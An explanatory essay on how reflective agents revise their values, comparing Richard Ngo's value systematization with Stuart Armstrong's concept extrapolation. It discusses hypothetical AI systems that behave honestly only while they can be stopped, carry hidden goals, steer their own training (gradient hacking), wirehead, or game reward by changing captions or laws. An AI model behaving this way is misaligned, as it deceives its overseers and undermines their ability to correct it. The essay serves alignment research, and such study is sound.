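# Value systematization and concept extrapolation: two accounts of how reflective agents revise their values

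## What it means to revise one's values by reflecting

People sometimes change what they care about by thinking about it. Philosophers have long studied such changes as part of ethics. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, began studying them because a capable enough AI system may also think about its goals, and nobody knows what goals it would end up with.

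Two accounts of the process come from that field. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes an agent that comes to represent its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader ones. Stuart Armstrong, formerly of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, works on concept extrapolation, in which an agent keeps its values and extends the concepts in them to situations it has not met before. He explains the idea at length in an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Both accounts bear on the practical worry that an advanced AI system might start with a decent mixture of values and reason its way to a single goal that it pursues without limit.

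### Values, means and world-models

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something it wants only for what that thing brings about. One way to tell them apart is to keep asking why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of someone who thinks it good to help people in need. Asked why, she says it is good that they get what they need, and asked why that is good, she might say it brings them pleasure. Sooner or later she can only reply that the last thing she named just is good. The example concerns what is good, but the same questions work on what a person wants.

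In the textbook picture, new information changes instrumental values but not terminal ones. Someone who learns that the shop has run out of orange juice no longer wants to drive there but still likes orange juice as much as before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this example in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and then point out that people fit the picture badly. After a hundred trips to the same grocery store, a driver may have grown fond of the route and miss it when he moves to another city. Yudkowsky had also remarked in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) that people who handle means and ends well in daily life get confused when they discuss them in the abstract. Ngo also doubts that motives divide cleanly into two kinds. The distinction is still worth keeping,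 because the change that worries him most is a good value going from terminal to instrumental.

Values also depend on a world-model, the agent's picture of what exists and how it behaves, including the concepts it uses to sort things. Ngo notes that it would be bizarre to value doing what God wants while believing in no gods. So when the world-model changes, a value may become ambiguous or stop making sense. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, uses death as an example. People could once define death as the stopping of the heart, because a stopped heart went together with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. Then medicine advanced, and a patient whose heart had stopped could be up and about the next day. Anyone who valued preventing deaths now had to work out which of those features they had cared about preventing.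 Armstrong calls this sort of breakdown, in which features that used to occur together no longer do, model splintering.

Reflection starts mostly from moral intuitions, which are verdicts about cases that people reach without deriving them from any principle, such as that it is wrong to lie to a frightened patient. Ngo's clearest example of systematization is utilitarians, who care primarily about maximizing welfare but who, he thinks, begin with much the same intuitions as everyone else. Armstrong describes people's initial values as somewhat jumbled. People live in many environments, real and imagined, and hold pieces of values in each, and he says in his AXRP interview that it is no surprise that large contradictions appear when somebody tries to formalize or extend the pieces. He does not believe that these pieces have a true essence of human value underneath them.

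### A nurse with four values

A nurse tells her patients the truth, keeps her colleagues' confidences, visits her friends when they are sick, and gives to beggars she meets. She holds all four as terminal values, so she would stay honest even if someone showed her that honesty did nothing for recovery rates. Each value is also tied to the context where she learned it. She learned to be truthful with patients, for example, and has never considered whether truthfulness forbids a surprise party. She has not ranked the four values or formed an opinion about what they have in common, and on most days she doesn't need to.

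Her values could change, or seem to change, in several ways, and only one of them is the subject here.

Other people can change the nurse's values without any thinking on her part, as the hospital would if it rewarded her for tactful silence until she no longer minded it. The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) thought people first acquire their values through others' influence too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he held that a newborn cries with no purpose, finds that crying brings food, and only then begins to cry in order to get it. What the child goes on to want depends heavily on how its parents respond. The closest equivalent in AI is training, in which an algorithm adjusts a network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs score better.

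Reflection can also correct her beliefs about what she values without changing the values themselves. Suppose she believes that she visits sick friends out of affection, then notices that she has skipped everyone who was too ill to know whether she came. She may conclude that she had wanted her friends' good opinion all along.

She may also think something through and come to care about something else. Yudkowsky and Soares mention people who at first saw no reason to care about slavery, because the enslaved were not of their tribe, but decided within their own lifetimes that it mattered. They read this as a change in whom a person ultimately cares about, and it is hard to read it as only a change of strategy.

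Discovering one's values and changing them can look the same from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences distinguishes two kinds of gap in a person's preferences. Some gaps have exactly one resolution, because a complete preference lies behind the apparent gap and can be found by observation or inference. Others have several possible resolutions. If the nurse's old values allowed only one answer, she discovered it. If they left several open and her thinking settled on one, she has changed, at least a little.

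Training and reflection may also be hard to separate in AI systems. Ngo suggests that a model might reason about how to trade off two goals in a novel situation, and that training might then write its conclusion into the weights. He also considers a model that reasons about its values intending to make its conclusions permanent in this way.

### What starts the reflection

Dewey thought that people begin to reflect on their conduct when habit or impulse fails them. This can happen because they lack the customary means, because circumstances have changed and the habit no longer works, or because people with different customs get in one another's way. The nurse can face both a conflict between her values and a case that none of them clearly covers.

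The nurse's values conflict when a colleague tells her in confidence that he gave a patient a double dose the night before. The patient, now recovering, asks the nurse why she had felt so ill. The nurse can't answer honestly without betraying her colleague, or evade the question without deceiving the patient. Her four values include no rule for deciding which should give way.

A woman in another country who has lost her house in a flood phones the nurse to ask for money, and it is unclear whether she counts as a beggar the nurse has met. The beggars the nurse has given to were in need, asked her for money, stood in front of her, and received the coins directly from her. The woman on the phone is also in need and asking, but she is not in front of the nurse, and the money would pass through a company. Until now, these features had always come together, so the nurse never had to wonder which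 of them she was responding to.

Neither case forces her to revise anything. She could follow her gut in the corridor and get on with her shift, but on Ngo's view she would be acting without having found out what she should do. He wrote in the discussion under his post that, before any systematizing, the question of the *right* way to settle such a conflict is not well-defined, because the agent has no procedure for settling it. One commenter objected that rule-followers do settle their conflicts, by hesitating and then making a choice that shows which rule weighed more. Another suggested that the mind stores the decision as an exception, so the rules become more fine-grained with experience, as a chess expert's do. Ngo replied to the first that rule-followers reject this sort of weighing, and that their rules often support lines of reasoning that lead to different answers. Much of the disagreement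 between Ngo and his critics is about how much this bothers an agent, and whether it bothers the agent enough to rebuild its values.

### Two ways the nurse could go

If she systematizes, she looks for something simple that covers all four values. An obvious candidate is people's welfare, since each of the four does people good. She comes to care terminally about welfare, and truthfulness, discretion, visits and alms become ways of serving it. This resolves both of her problems, at least in principle: she tells the patient about the dose if telling does more good than silence, and the flood victim matters as much as the man at the hospital gate. But honesty is now only a means, so she will lie to a patient when the lie helps. Ngo describes the same change in someone who starts out valuing honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian and begins lying whenever it is useful. She might also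 skip visiting a sick friend to work an extra shift and send the pay abroad. How far she goes depends on how she weighs simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, the tendency to preserve the values she already has. A more conservative nurse might only start giving to a wider range of strangers.

If she extrapolates, she keeps all four values and extends the concepts in them to the new cases, preserving as much of their meaning as she can. For the appeal, she asks which features of "a beggar I meet" had mattered. She sends money if it was the need and the request, but not if it was the encounter. Either way, she keeps giving at the gate for its own sake. For the overdose, she asks what had counted as a confidence. Colleagues had told her about divorces and job applications, never about something they had done to the patient in front of her, so she may decide that her promise of silence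 did not cover that. She ends with the same four values, two of them more precisely defined, but she may be just as unprepared for the next odd case.

Ngo and Armstrong are answering slightly different questions, so both could be right. Ngo is guessing at what might happen to an AI system's values whether or not anyone intends it. Armstrong is mostly proposing something that engineers should build. In the interview, he corrects himself to say that goals would keep pace with a changing world-model artificially, not naturally.

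### Why it matters for AI

How much a tester can learn by watching an AI system depends on which of the two routes the system takes. Ngo expects an advanced system to pick up a mixture of values early in training, including many that its users approve of, such as obedience, reliability and honesty. He thinks extreme misbehaviour is unlikely at that stage because it would conflict with many of these values at once. But the mixture might also include curiosity and a taste for acquiring tools, and the system might systematize those into the goal of gaining power over the world. It could then go on being honest and helpful because that is useful while people can still stop it. Ngo points out that very little inside the system would need to change, except that good conduct would go from a terminal goal to an instrumental one. Testers might not see the shift, since something unfamiliar may trigger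 it only after deployment. He compares the system to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what he wants from power only after winning the election.

On that account, the nurse's good record from before the shift is sincere but a poor guide to what she does afterward. Her first hundred honest conversations are strong evidence about the next one only while she values honesty for its own sake. If she instead extrapolates her concept of honesty, they remain decent evidence because she still holds the old value, though she may extend it in a way her patients would not have chosen.

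Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic than Ngo. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, they write that early progress on giving an AI humane goals "might be undone in an afternoon" if it reflects and finds that it would rather have others. They reason that an agent uses its current preferences to judge what its preferences should be. Natural selection shaped people to spread their genes, yet people who reflect do not choose to spend their lives at sperm and egg donor clinics; they would rather love a few children. An AI would likewise correct itself by its own standards rather than its designers'.

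This is a good argument that reflection will not repair bad values, but it seems weaker as an argument that reflection will ruin good ones. By the same reasoning, an agent that values honesty for its own sake has a motive to keep valuing it. Yudkowsky and Soares do describe one way reflection could ruin good values. An AI might have an impulse toward curiosity without valuing the impulse, recognize it as a rough substitute for calculating what a piece of information is worth, and remove it once it can do the calculation. So a lot depends on whether a system values its good impulses. Ngo expects early advanced systems to be, if anything, more conservative than people, because human brains have much tighter limits on size and data and so need simplicity more. Some of the systematized values he lists, such as benevolence toward other agents, are also fairly benign.

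At the extreme, a drift toward simpler and broader values could end in a simple maximizing goal. Ngo doubts the most absurd version, in which a system cares only about making some type of molecular squiggle, and finds a goal such as maximizing power more plausible. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a realistic AI to have a mixture of strange goals. A simple maximizing goal has three properties, and other goals can have some of them without the rest. It is brief, meaning that the agent can state it in few of the concepts it already has. It is broad, meaning that it applies everywhere and not just in one setting. It is also unlimited, meaning that more is always better. "Fill the universe with as much diamond as possible", one of the deliberately unrealistic examples in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, has all three properties. "Keep this ward at twenty degrees" is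 only brief. "See that everyone has enough to eat" is brief and broad, but it has a limit, because an agent could finish the job. A long weighted list of human goods, to be increased for everybody forever, is broad and unlimited but not brief.

Much of the danger comes from wanting something without limit. An agent that can never have enough diamond always has a use for another factory, and a reason to keep running so that it can build one. But Ngo defines systematization only as a movement toward simpler and broader values, with no mention of limits. A nurse who has come to care about everyone's welfare might want people to have enough or to have as much as possible, and it would take a further argument to get her from the first to the second.

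## Value systematization: replacing many values with a few general ones

Ngo wrote *Value systematization* in October 2023 because he found many discussions of AI risk confused. People argued about whether an AI would be "coherent" when that word was hard to define for a neural network. He tried to describe how an AI's values might become more coherent, and he considers this process the most plausible way for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can perform tasks in a wide range of domains, to acquire goals broad enough to give it a reason to take over.

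### Values, goals and strategies

Ngo defines a value as a concept that an agent finds desirable for its own sake, such as happiness, freedom, respect or love. A goal is an outcome that instantiates a value, like a successful career or a good partner. A strategy is a way of achieving a goal, which the agent typically drops once it stops being useful. The nurse might value friendship, have the goal of seeing a sick friend on Sunday, and take the early bus as her strategy. If the bus stops running, she will find another way to get there, unless she has come to value the ride for its own sake. Ngo uses "goal" to cover fuzzy cases like that one.

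One reader asked where honesty fits. A strict believer in honesty won't tell one lie now for a 10% chance of avoiding twenty lies later, although that lie would prevent two on average. So honesty doesn't seem to be an outcome she is trying to bring about. Ngo answered that honesty is a value insofar as people care about it intrinsically, and that it can also be a strategy for the same people.

Values are concepts. People often replace several narrow concepts with one broad concept as they learn about the world, and Ngo thinks something very similar can happen to their values.

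### The comparison with science

He starts with beliefs. In belief systematization, an agent learns to represent its earlier beliefs as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. Newtonian mechanics became a special case of general relativity, and Euclidean geometry became a special case of a geometry without the parallel postulate. Evolutionary theory explained most animal behaviour as examples of traits that increase genetic fitness. Everyday cases include guessing a hidden motive that explains someone's odd behaviour, or making sense of a confusing game by learning its rules.

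The closest parallel Ngo could find in AI was grokking, and he writes that if he had to sum up value systematization in a phrase, it would be "grokking values". When researchers keep training a network long after its error on the training examples has levelled off, its performance on new examples sometimes improves dramatically. The standard explanation is that training favours simple solutions, which generalize well.

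Systematizing can also change the old beliefs, and much of Ngo's argument depends on this. Before Darwin, people had a messy notion, mixed up with theology, that organisms were well fitted to their surroundings. After Darwin, they realized that this concept had been underspecified, and they changed what they meant by "fitness". Ngo thinks that values can change in the same way, so someone who systematizes her honesty may also change her idea of what counts as lying.

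Ngo gave the Darwin example in reply to a commenter who thought that agents could add general concepts and leave the specific ones alone. The commenter imagined an agent with a perfect world-model that loves two people, Alice and Bob. It might work to improve the whole economy because that helps them, but it would value everyone else's welfare only as a means to theirs. On this view, people who drift from particular attachments to general principles have forgotten which was the end and which was the means. Ngo agreed about the imaginary agent and that forgetting probably explains part of what people do. But people don't have perfect world-models, and he thinks they mostly systematize because it makes their values better defined.

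### Simplicity against conservatism

Someone systematizing beliefs has to balance simplicity against fit with the data. Values have no data to fit in that sense, so someone systematizing them has to balance simplicity against conservatism instead. Ngo calls simplicity and conservatism meta-values because they bear on which values to have.

Utilitarianism is the most extreme case of favoring simplicity over conservatism. In principle, it gives a clear answer to questions that leave other people stuck. It also leads to a number of conclusions that most people find repugnant, which is why Ngo thinks it mainly attracts people who care far more about simplicity than conservatism. One commenter called it only an *attempted* systematization, because a principle can be simple and still fail to cover the values it was supposed to replace. He compared it to a theory that the world is an infinite jumble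 of random stuff, which is simpler than our best physics but makes absurd predictions when examined in detail.

Ngo's other human examples give more weight to conservatism. In one, someone's many separate concerns about people harming nature develop into an identity as an environmentalist. Perhaps she hated litter on her beach and was upset when the council felled an old oak. She still cares about both, and now also about a peat bog she will never visit. In another, a child who loves winning games grows up to want large-scale achievements. That change seems less conservative, because the adult may no longer care who wins at cards, although she would probably recognize the old wish in the new one. Ngo also lists people extending their concern from themselves and those nearby to a far wider moral circle.

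Ngo's last example comes from moral foundations theory, which psychologists use to sort moral intuitions into five families. He thinks that many Westerners have come to treat one of these, concern about harm and care, as the real basis of morality, and the other four as instrumental to it. These people are much less likely than others to condemn an act that breaks a taboo but hurts nobody, such as eating a dead person who had consented.

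A commenter pointed out that, according to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, this way of thinking is most prominent among educated Westerners and less so among working-class ones. Perhaps people picked up the habit of systematizing from science and then applied it to their values. If so, Ngo's best evidence reflects a habit of one culture rather than a general tendency of minds. An AI trained on what educated people write might still acquire the habit.

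Most of Ngo's examples are moral preferences, and he thinks people have a stronger urge to systematize in morality than anywhere else. We rarely feel any need to systematize our taste in food, for example. He therefore warns against generalizing too much from human morality, and says that AIs may well systematize their values much less than people do.

### Kulveit's objection

Ngo distinguishes low-level from high-level systematization. A child who forms the concept of a cat after seeing a dozen cats is doing the low-level kind. High-level systematization, the subject of his post, is more explicit, as with relativity or utilitarianism.

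Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments that "there isn't any special systematization and concretization process" in people. He relied on predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and acts to make the predictions come true. The brain's models form a hierarchy, and each layer adjusts to balance its errors against the more concrete layers below it and the more abstract ones above. For example, a person's brain has a fixed expectation about her body temperature. From this and the sensation of cold, it learns a more general "goal-belief" that she needs to stay warm, along with beliefs about clothing that serve it. By adulthood she has a hierarchy of these beliefs, which constantly adjusts in both directions. Kulveit thinks the puzzle is how brains keep the hierarchy mostly stable.

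Ngo replied that this describes low-level systematization. He suggested that high-level systematization might be more complicated and use whatever machinery the brain has on top of prediction, such as abstract reasoning. His evidence was that some people systematize far more than others of comparable intelligence. If everyone's brain constantly does low-level systematization, something else must explain the difference, which he calls "high-level systematization."

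Kulveit was not persuaded, because he thought you get a lot of the high-level kind just by running the low-level process on language. His example was the American Declaration of Independence. Its wording about life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness sounded to him as if someone had found words that resonated with what people already felt, rather than reasoned from other abstract values. He also doubted that many self-described hardcore utilitarians really are utilitarians. They looked to him more like people in whom a somewhat confused verbal part fights with other parts and sometimes suppresses them. Another commenter agreed and called the stated principle a map of a person's values. Someone who follows the principle when it conflicts with their actual values will probably feel bad afterwards, because the old values are still there.

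I think Kulveit's argument about the mechanism is stronger than Ngo's. Ngo's reply shows a difference between people that needs explaining, but a single process could produce it if some people apply that process to far more talk and argument than others do. It's less clear that this weakens the wider account. An internally divided utilitarian may still give away most of her salary because of the verbal part of her, and Ngo is worried about a change in what an agent does with its power.

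The objection does matter for what to expect from AI. Kulveit thought machine learning systems resembled the intuitive, fuzzy process more than the abstract one. He wrote this in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length in words, so it is now a weaker reason to doubt that high-level systematization is relevant.

### From training to systematized values

Ngo thinks it already makes some sense to speak of an AI assistant's values. An assistant often has to decide which instructions to follow and how, and one can model these decisions as balancing values such as obedience, brevity and kindness.

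He expects the values that an AGI picks up early in training to be closely connected to the strategies that earn high reward. Alongside honesty and other values that users welcome, these may include some that users approve of only in certain contexts, such as forming emotional connections with people or coordinating with other AIs. Users may also mistakenly reward behavior that they consistently disapprove of, such as appearing trustworthy when the AI isn't, or stockpiling resources for itself.

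The trouble would start if the AI systematized this mixture. Ngo lists some ways it could go:

| Values from early training | What they might become |
|---|---|
| Emotional connections with people, or appearing trustworthy | Gaining influence over people |
| Curiosity, access to tools, or stockpiling resources | Gaining power over the world |
| Human morality and coordination with other AIs | Benevolence towards other agents |
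| Obedience and human morality | Doing what the human would have wanted in some idealized setting |
| Obedience and appearing trustworthy | Getting high reward |
| Getting high reward | Maximizing a certain type of molecular squiggle |

Ngo counts benevolence and idealized obedience as helpful outcomes, so he doesn't regard systematization as bad in itself. But obedience and the wish to appear trustworthy each occur in two rows with quite different results. An AI could easily start with all the values in the left-hand column, and we can't tell from the list which results would follow. Ngo acknowledges that systematization seems hard to predict or detect, and he thinks this creates risk if the AI is in a novel situation where it could seize power.

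Ngo has doubts about the last two rows. His doubts about squiggles apply to extreme maximizers in general. His doubt about reward is that it means something only during training, so an AI that cared only about reward would have no clear way to apply that value after release. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, suggested that AIs could care about reward on the condition that the episode ends up in the training data. Ngo finds this condition messy because, for instance, it's unclear what it requires when developers are fine-tuning several versions of the model at once. He expects further systematization to push such an AI towards values that are well defined in more situations, including those with no reward.

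One commenter found it odd that an AI would come to want power for its own sake. Human political movements seek power in order to do something with it, and in the usual account of AI risk, AIs would too. Ngo replied that the usual account still needs an explanation of what the terminal goals are, and that they are probably related to what the agent was rewarded for in training, which will likely include curiosity, access to tools and the like. I think this is a fair answer about where the AI's initial values come from, but it does less to show that the AI would merge them into a desire for power rather than just staying curious and acquisitive.

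### Simplicity and conservatism inside a network

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly making small changes to its weights in whichever direction most reduces the error. Ngo looks for sources of both meta-values in this process.

Some of the conservatism would come from the small size of training updates, which should by default change the network's representations of its values only slowly. Core values encoded in early layers may be more likely to survive, because the error signal may fade as it travels back through the network, which can make those layers harder to change. Developers might also build in conservatism on purpose, for example by making the updates smaller, because a model whose core parts kept shifting would behave unreliably.

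Training also favours simplicity. Neural networks trained by gradient descent are known to prefer simple solutions. Developers usually strengthen this preference with techniques such as weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero, and they will probably invent more because simpler models generalize better to new tasks. Ngo also suggests that if developers reward an AI for accurately describing its intentions before it starts a task, it may learn to favour intentions that it can describe and justify quickly. Exceptions make an intention take longer to explain, so the AI might drop them over time.

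He doesn't claim to know how to measure any of this. How far the weights have moved is probably a poor measure of conservatism, because systematization could preserve most of a model's goals while dramatically changing which are terminal and which are instrumental. He would prefer a measure based on circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular computations, but in 2023 he could only point to research that might lead to one.

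Another problem with simplicity is that it depends on which concepts the agent already has. Suppose an agent wants one particular gear to keep turning, but the gear repairs itself, losing atoms and gaining new ones until there's no clear line between this gear and some other gear. If the agent has a clear concept of "the gear that moves the piston", it may be much simpler to value that. The commenter who had described Alice and Bob objected that this agent has only found out what it cared about all along. I don't think the example can settle whether the objection is right, since it doesn't specify what the agent would have wanted before anyone raised the possibility of a swap.

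A simple value may also require a complicated agent, so systematizing might not make the AI simpler overall. A utilitarian, for example, cares about one thing but needs a detailed model of the world to work out what will promote it. Ngo used to think this extra computation was the main force against systematization, but he changed his mind for two reasons. A utilitarian can work out once that keeping promises usually helps and then keep them by default. People with many unsystematic rules also have a lot to work out, like the religious scholars who endlessly debate how each rule in the Bible or Torah applies to modern life. Ngo admits that a proper treatment would need a more sophisticated notion of simplicity than he has.

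### Training the values in, or reasoning to them

Gradient descent could do all the systematizing by gradually favouring a simpler circuit that produces the same rewarded behaviour as several old ones. The model would not have to think about its values. Alternatively, the model could reason its way to a conclusion about its values, which training would then fix in the weights. If it reasoned *with the intention* of getting training to do this, it would be gradient hacking, i.e. deliberately steering its own training.

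Conservatism works differently in the two cases. Under gradient descent alone, old values persist because small steps change them slowly, and enough steps could still remove them. A model that reasons might keep a value because it cares about it, and might refuse a simpler replacement however long it thought.

Critics made opposite objections to this part of the account. One noted that people mostly systematize when they apply their full powers of reasoning to moral philosophy, so the human examples don't support a story about training algorithms. Another liked the account as a description of training but not of self-reflection. He worried that if an AI suddenly gained the ability to modify itself, its values might change for idiosyncratic reasons, without the guardrails that people have. Ngo asked why reflection should go differently in AIs when the account seems to describe it well in humans.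 Judging by these criticisms, Ngo seems to have some human evidence for the reasoning version and some machine learning evidence for the training version, and to connect them mostly by analogy.

### Value concretization

An agent can also satisfy simplicity and conservatism by making its values narrower and more specific, which Ngo calls value concretization. Suppose an AI learns to value acquiring resources, and developers then fine-tune it in environments where money is the only resource. In those environments, an AI that values acquiring money earns as much reward as one that values acquiring resources. If "money" is the simpler concept, the broader value may disappear as fine-tuning continues. The AI would then value land or computing power only for the money they could earn.

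People do this too. They begin by wanting to do good in general and end up caring mainly about one cause, or begin by caring about friendship and end up caring about particular friends. These changes don't require an argument or a conflict between values.

The two processes can also work together. If an AI has ten values and systematizes nine of them into one, the tenth adds as much complexity as the other nine now do together. Concretization might then drop the tenth to simplify the AI's values. If the tenth were honesty, this would be a bad result even if the other nine had combined into something harmless.

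Ngo finds concretization most interesting as a possible protection against hidden goals. An AI might behave well only to get into a position to pursue some other goal later. It would earn the same reward as an AI with good values, but it would also have to carry a hidden goal that rarely affects what it does. It might be simpler to drop the hidden goal and value the good behaviour directly, which a network could do by pruning circuits it doesn't use. Good values that had become mere means might then turn back into ends, and Ngo suggests that this pressure could be constant. I wouldn't rely on it much, because an AI that reminds itself of its hidden goal whenever it decides how to behave is using that circuit all the time.

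### What Ngo has said since

At the end of the 2023 post, Ngo acknowledges that value systematization is very speculative, but defends it as a step towards better defining even more speculative ideas, such as coherence.

He still held the view in January 2024, when he commented on shard theory in *ricraz's Shortform*, his page for brief notes. Shard theory holds that a mind's motives consist of many small pieces, or shards, each active in certain contexts. He agreed with much of the theory but thought its supporters underrated what shards could form together. In his view, ordinary moral shards, such as caring about other people's welfare, can combine into a utilitarian part of the mind that reasons about consequences in a way none of them did alone.

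Ngo later left OpenAI to research coalitions, virtue ethics and the foundations of cooperation, according to The Metagame podcast episode *The Case For Virtue Ethics In The Age of AGI*. His posts from early 2026 reflect those interests. In the two that deal most directly with an agent's goals, he neither uses the term "value systematization" nor retracts the idea.

*On Goal-Models* (Ngo, 2026) proposes describing an intelligent agent's goals as a model of how the agent wants the world to be, rather than as a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible state of the world. Ngo calls utility functions global but shallow because they usually score simple features, such as individuals' welfare, that one can evaluate almost anywhere. He considers goal-models local but deep. Someone building a cathedral has a detailed sense of how its parts should fit together, but may not know how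 to compare a 40% chance of one cathedral with a 60% chance of another. Agents also have models of themselves, such as "I'm a good person", and choose goals and plans that fit those models. Ngo describes the idea as still fairly undeveloped.

As far as I can tell, this changes the emphasis of Ngo's 2023 account more than its content. That account used utilitarianism as its model of successful simplification, whereas *On Goal-Models* treats welfare functions as typical of a view of goals that leaves out much of what they are like. An agent that chooses goals to fit its idea of itself sounds rather conservative, although Ngo doesn't make the connection. He has also moved closer to Kulveit by drawing on predictive processing, but he objects that the theory treats a mind as something that generates outputs and doesn't adequately explain how the mind's disagreeing parts reach a consensus.

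In *Aligning to Virtues*, Ngo proposes giving AIs virtues such as integrity and kindness. He argues that AIs with values about outcomes have a reason to acquire power, while AIs with strict rules are safer but inflexible. A person who follows a rule against lying may still mislead you, but one with the virtue of honesty will try to make sure you have understood her. Ngo also expects virtues to be harder to reason away, because someone who thinks in terms of consequences can talk himself into a white lie far more easily than someone strongly committed to honesty. In 2023 he had used the example of a person who stops believing in honesty to show how systematization can undermine a good value. He now hopes that the right kind of honesty would resist it.

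This kind of honesty is broader than the rule it generalizes, so moving from the rule to the value looks like systematization, but it doesn't produce anything to maximize. Another post from the same month, *Distributed vs centralized agents*, describes values that work in a similar way. If the citizens of a dictatorship each value honesty, they can find out how many of them hate the dictator and act together without a leader, even if they don't share terminal values.

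Readers raised doubts about the proposal. One argued that people agree on the names of virtues but disagree enormously about how to apply them. Ngo grants that virtues leave an AI more leeway, which makes it harder to tell whether the training worked, and that identifying the right virtues will take both theory and experiments. Disagreement about how to apply virtues is a problem of extending concepts to new cases, and it would remain even if an AI never simplified its values.

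## Concept extrapolation: carrying a value into situations it was not made for

People learn what honesty is from cases in which several features occur together: the speaker says what she believes, the listener comes away with a true belief, and nobody feels cheated afterwards. But an advertisement can mislead using only accurate statements, which makes it honest in one respect and dishonest in another. Armstrong thinks nearly all concepts are like this. In a primer, Franklin and colleagues, including Armstrong, claim that every human concept outside mathematics refers to a collection of correlated features rather than to anything fundamental. As long as the features occur together, nobody has to decide which of them the concept is about.

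### The changing definition of death

Suppose engineers today gave an AI police officer the old definition of death, under which anyone whose heart has stopped is dead. Franklin and colleagues point out that it would arrest heart transplant surgeons, because it would conclude that they had killed their patients.

People dealt with this by changing the definition. "Death" now generally means brain death, and "clinical death" covers the old case of the stopped heart. The new definition no longer refers to the heart but keeps most of what had made death matter, above all its permanence. It also depends on a correlation, because a dead brain means permanent loss only while nobody can repair one. If doctors learned to heal or reconstruct brains, the definition would have to change again.

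One might object that death always meant the permanent loss of the person, and that doctors have only found better tests for it. That definition works for the transplant patient, but less well for someone whose rebuilt brain has her character without her memories, because "the person" is also a bundle of features that have always gone together. Armstrong wants a good way of getting from one imperfect picture of the world to the next, which doesn't require a final definition.

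### Four terms

Armstrong and his co-authors use "model splintering" for the breakdown of any concept and "concept extrapolation" for the response to it. When the breakdown leaves a value, goal or reward unclear, they call it "value splintering", and they call extending the value "value extrapolation". Many concepts can splinter without affecting anyone's values. Armstrong remarks in his AXRP interview that hardly anyone cares about blockchains for their own sake, so nobody has to work out what valuing one would mean in strange circumstances.

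An example in *Reward splintering for AI design* shows the difference. An AI talks to people one at a time, and afterwards each person clicks to report being happy or disappointed with the conversation. The AI gets a reward of 1 for "happy" and 0 for "disappointed". It then starts tracking whether people arrived in a good mood. This helps it predict the clicks but gives it no reason to doubt that they determine the reward.

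Next, the AI starts tracking smiles and finds that people who smile almost always click "happy". The reward might now be for clicks, for smiles, or for some mixture. This makes no difference yet, because an AI that pursues either will usually get both. But then someone smiles and leaves before the survey, and someone else clicks "happy" at random out of boredom. The reward itself has now splintered, because the AI has to know which of these to pursue.

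An AI can also separate the features through its own actions. Suppose its goal includes enforcing the law. In training, the law is fixed, and the AI can only enforce it or fail to. A more powerful AI might be able to meet its goal by getting the law changed to something easier to enforce. *Reward splintering for AI design* recommends extra caution in such cases.

Happiness is a bundle of this kind. Happy people tend to smile and say they are happy, and they are also biological creatures with a continuous identity, which usually goes unmentioned. People with frozen face muscles can't smile but can certainly be happy. It's harder to say whether someone who can't form new memories is truly happy, or whether a simple program that prints "I am happy" forever should count as happy at all.

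For a scientist who only wants to describe the world, these are questions about useful vocabulary. She can use one word for the happiness of people with amnesia and another for everyone else's if that helps. But if an AI whose job is to increase happiness decides that people with amnesia don't have "true happiness", it no longer has a reason to protect theirs and may sacrifice it to other goals.

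### Happy faces and their captions

Armstrong's toy example uses pictures of faces. In the training pictures, every smiling face has the caption "happy" and every unsmiling face has the caption "sad". The AI gets its reward according to these captions. Later, it becomes able to change the captions on the pictures it produces, and it makes unsmiling faces captioned "happy". The expression and the caption had always agreed in training, so nothing there had distinguished one from the other.

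Armstrong and his colleagues turned this into a benchmark. When the AI finds that expression and caption no longer match, it has to produce several possible interpretations of its reward. Armstrong notes that most machine learning methods produce only one.

It's not obvious how many candidate extensions of a value there should be. Armstrong illustrates this with images that show one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. A computer can find hundreds, since any small curve in either zero is enough to tell it from a one. The other data the AI sees, even if unlabelled, narrows these down. If it meets many images with a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom. If it meets images in which only the left half of a digit has changed, it needs a different distinction. So on Armstrong's account,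 the agent's world-model largely determines which extensions of a value it will consider.

Armstrong thinks it is harder to get a good candidate onto the list than to choose it from the list. Suppose developers train an AI on videos of happy people, and it fills the universe with such videos. "Make videos of happy people" fits the training data perfectly, and "make people happy" fits slightly worse. But an AI with a good world-model should work out fairly easily that the videos show actual people, and certainly more easily than it could fit the data to stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. Armstrong strongly believes this but says he has not proved it. He also hopes for a formula that would identify and exclude wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of whatever measures its reward instead of doing what the reward was for, and he gave 40% odds that a good enough one exists.

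### Ontological crises

Before Armstrong, Peter de Blanc asked what happens to an agent's goal when its picture of the world changes. His *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) calls an agent's model of its environment its "ontology", and describes the crisis that follows when the agent adopts a new ontology in which its old goal is not well defined. In his example, an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new ontology may not mention them at all.

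Designers could avoid this problem by defining the goal entirely in terms of what the agent perceives, since its senses stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc rejected this approach because designers care about what happens in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent might tamper with the signal.

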